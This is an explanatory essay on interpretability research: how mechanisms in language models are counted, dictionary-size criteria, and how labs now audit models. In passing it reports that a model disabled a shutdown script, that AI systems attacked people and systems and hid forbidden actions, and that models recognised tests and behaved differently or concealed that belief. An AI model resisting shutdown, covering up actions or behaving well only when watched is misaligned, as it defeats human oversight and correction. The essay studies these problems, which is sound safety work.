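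Craver argues in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that even after a phenomenon is chosen, convention partly determines whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and the next begins. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition feature for plain sums and for predicting the year of a journal volume. Even knowing every connection in the model might not settle whether this is one mechanism that works in two settings or two mechanisms that share a part.

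A realist can accept much of this. Once someone has specified a phenomenon, which parts make a difference to it is a matter of fact, and a researcher can get it wrong. Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is that changing the part should change the phenomenon, and producing the phenomenon should change the part. On this view, the mechanisms are as real as the landscape in the example of the hills, and only their total number depends on a further decision.

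Some interpretability researchers defend a stronger realism, in which the network's structure determines its basic units. If Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues are right about neurons, researchers can discover these units instead of choosing them. That would settle the number of units, but not the number of mechanisms they form. Where many neurons contribute to one fact, as Shone and Dunlap found, researchers still have to decide which neurons to count as part of the mechanism for that fact.

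### Choosing a level of detail by rule

Researchers could make that decision with a general rule, such as choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, counting both the bits needed to write down the dictionary and the bits needed to describe the data with it. Describing the data with too few entries takes many bits, but a dictionary with an entry for every data point is itself very large, so the best size is in between. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied this idea to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). For images of handwritten digits, it favored latents for substantial line segments over latents for entire memorized digits or tiny fragments.

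Under this rule, an entry earns its place if it saves more bits than it costs:

$$T\,p\,s > B$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $p$ is the share of tokens on which the entry is active, $s$ is the number of bits it saves each time, and $B$ is the number of bits needed to write it down. For example, if an entry is a direction with 4,096 numbers at eight bits each, and it saves ten bits per use, it has to be active about 3,300 times to qualify. That is about once per 4.6 billion tokens in a text of 15 trillion tokens, or once per 46 million in a text of 150 billion. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, a hundred times as much text justifies roughly a hundred times as many entries.

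The number of mechanisms given by the shortest-description criterion depends on the text, the level of precision and the coding scheme. The coding scheme matters because it determines which patterns need their own entries. If blue squares are especially common, a scheme that treats all entries as independent may save space by adding an entry for "blue square". A scheme that can also record which colors and shapes go together doesn't need that entry.

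Describing the model's weights instead of its activations would remove the need to choose a text. But no general procedure can find the shortest description of an object, and even if researchers had that description, they could divide it into parts in more than one way. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in the small networks either, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

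Another candidate rule is causal independence, which treats two mechanisms as separate if researchers can change either without affecting the other. The two pathways that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 would count separately if the model could still get the last digit right after researchers disabled the pathway that estimates the sum's rough size. Taken literally, the rule would count every weight as a mechanism, because each can be changed independently. It therefore needs a minimum size for the effects that matter, and it gives a range of counts because the count depends on that minimum. Suppose that disabling one pathway makes another 3% less accurate. They are two mechanisms if researchers ignore effects below 5%, but one if they ignore only effects below 1%.

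Backup components, like those in GPT-2 small, complicate such tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a model, because it keeps such experiments from giving clean information. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. An explanation would have to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. That might eliminate many of the rival explanations, but they didn't test how many would remain.

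A third possibility is to draw only the distinctions useful for a stated task. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers derived a single direction from just one pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting it from the model's activations made the model less aware of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%.

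If we count mechanisms by what is useful to distinguish, the number depends on the purpose. For some purposes, a model's awareness of being tested could count as one mechanism, but someone who wanted to know how the model recognizes a test might have to separate dozens of clues, such as implausible names or tidy scenarios. Even for a given purpose, there is sometimes no single number, because explanations with different numbers of parts can be equally useful.

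People who need only prediction and control may not mind if the number of mechanisms is poorly defined. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which critics warned that an intervention could work by activating a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. One reply was that the resulting explanation still made it possible to predict and control the model. That is a reasonable defense of a tool for steering models, but it would not justify using the explanation in an inventory, which would then include a dormant pathway.

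### What the laboratories pursue instead

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved toward judging interpretability by its uses. In December 2025, DeepMind's team explained its change of course, saying it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. Models had also begun to show behavior worth investigating directly, such as recognizing tests or resisting shutdown. Most existing techniques worked poorly on this behavior because it involved large models, complex environments and long written reasoning. A model that writes thousands of tokens and uses tools runs its network many times, so an account of a single pass explains only a small part of what it does.

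The team's experience with SAEs is especially relevant to counting. The researchers spent much of 2024 on them, partly trying to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. In hindsight, they didn't know what a reduction meant if some error remained. Zero error would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic.

The researchers learned more from tasks with a clear result. They predicted, for instance, that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal. The team now recommends choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded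 that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated that shutdown did, it always complied.

Anthropic had more urgent reasons in December 2026. Lindsey points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people and systems over the internet or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Its written reasoning may not reveal this, since newer models can do more without writing anything down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text looks more tractable.

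*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a translator. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

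This method has no dictionary, so there is no list to complete, and its descriptions can combine ordinary words in an unlimited number of ways. The descriptions are also harder to check. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to the explanation, and that the describing model may invent thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they used independent methods to check their case studies.

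The case for continuing with full reverse-engineering is that it helps when a shortcut stops working. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares today's practical methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Full reverse-engineering is more like using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

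The essay offers some evidence of progress. The circuit researchers found in 2022 for identifying indirect objects had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer circuits for behaviors of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, researchers got the newer circuits by training new models with sparse connections, so the results don't show that existing frontier models contain circuits as simple. Even in the sparse models, neurons picked at random are usually much harder to interpret.

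One commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding is achievable even in principle. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong, which takes all of the model's detail. The commenter sees little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than current methods do. The essay's author admits that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

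DeepMind's team doesn't want such work to stop, and calls it one bet among several. Commercial interest continues too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Measures that need no total

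Researchers can report progress without knowing how many features or mechanisms a model has. A common measure is the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{explained}}$ is its loss when the explained part (such as an SAE's reconstruction) replaces the original activations, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the share recovered is 95%. If the baseline uses a less damaging replacement than zeros, and its loss is 7.0, the share recovered by the same SAE is 90%.

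The percentage also treats equal increases in loss alike, whatever the starting loss. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reaching the lower values takes much more training. Studying a circuit usually requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may degrade performance further. Like other measures weighted by use, the share recovered can miss almost everything rare.

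A high score doesn't require anyone to understand the latents, either. The OpenAI essay favors a stricter test, in which researchers replace real activations with ones simulated from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. It also proposes testing whether circuits are necessary and sufficient for the behavior they explain. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones.

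Another option is to take a sample of prompts and report the share for which researchers can explain the model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They hadn't drawn those prompts at random, so the figure doesn't apply to Claude's use in general. If researchers explained 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, they would estimate the share for all such conversations at 30%, give or take about three percentage points, regardless of the number of mechanisms.

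The result would still depend on what counts as an explanation. Under a loose standard, a graph that accounts for half of an answer might qualify. The sample would also contain few rare or dangerous requests, and a thousand successful explanations might all involve the same few hundred mechanisms.

A related target covers only the concepts in use at a given moment. In a summary of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help people to "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. The total for each moment is much smaller than the total for the whole model, but someone still has to estimate how many active concepts the method missed. A model could also do its most harmful reasoning in the remaining 10%.

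For safety, starting with a fixed list of dangerous behaviors may be more useful. If a company lists 20 and can reliably detect the mechanisms behind 15, its coverage is 75%. Researchers can check such claims by planting a behavior in a model. In one experiment that DeepMind's team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their translator did better than baselines at investigating deliberately misaligned models.

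The list leaves out dangers nobody thought of, and the tests may be easier than the real problem. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a poor benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to calculate the risk directly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would watch for structure as it forms during training and use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behavior. They would then use that estimate and a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if no test had produced one. Probabilities add up to one, so the calculation doesn't require a count of mechanisms. It does require a definition of catastrophe, an accurate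 description of the situations the model will face, and estimators that ARC is still trying to develop.
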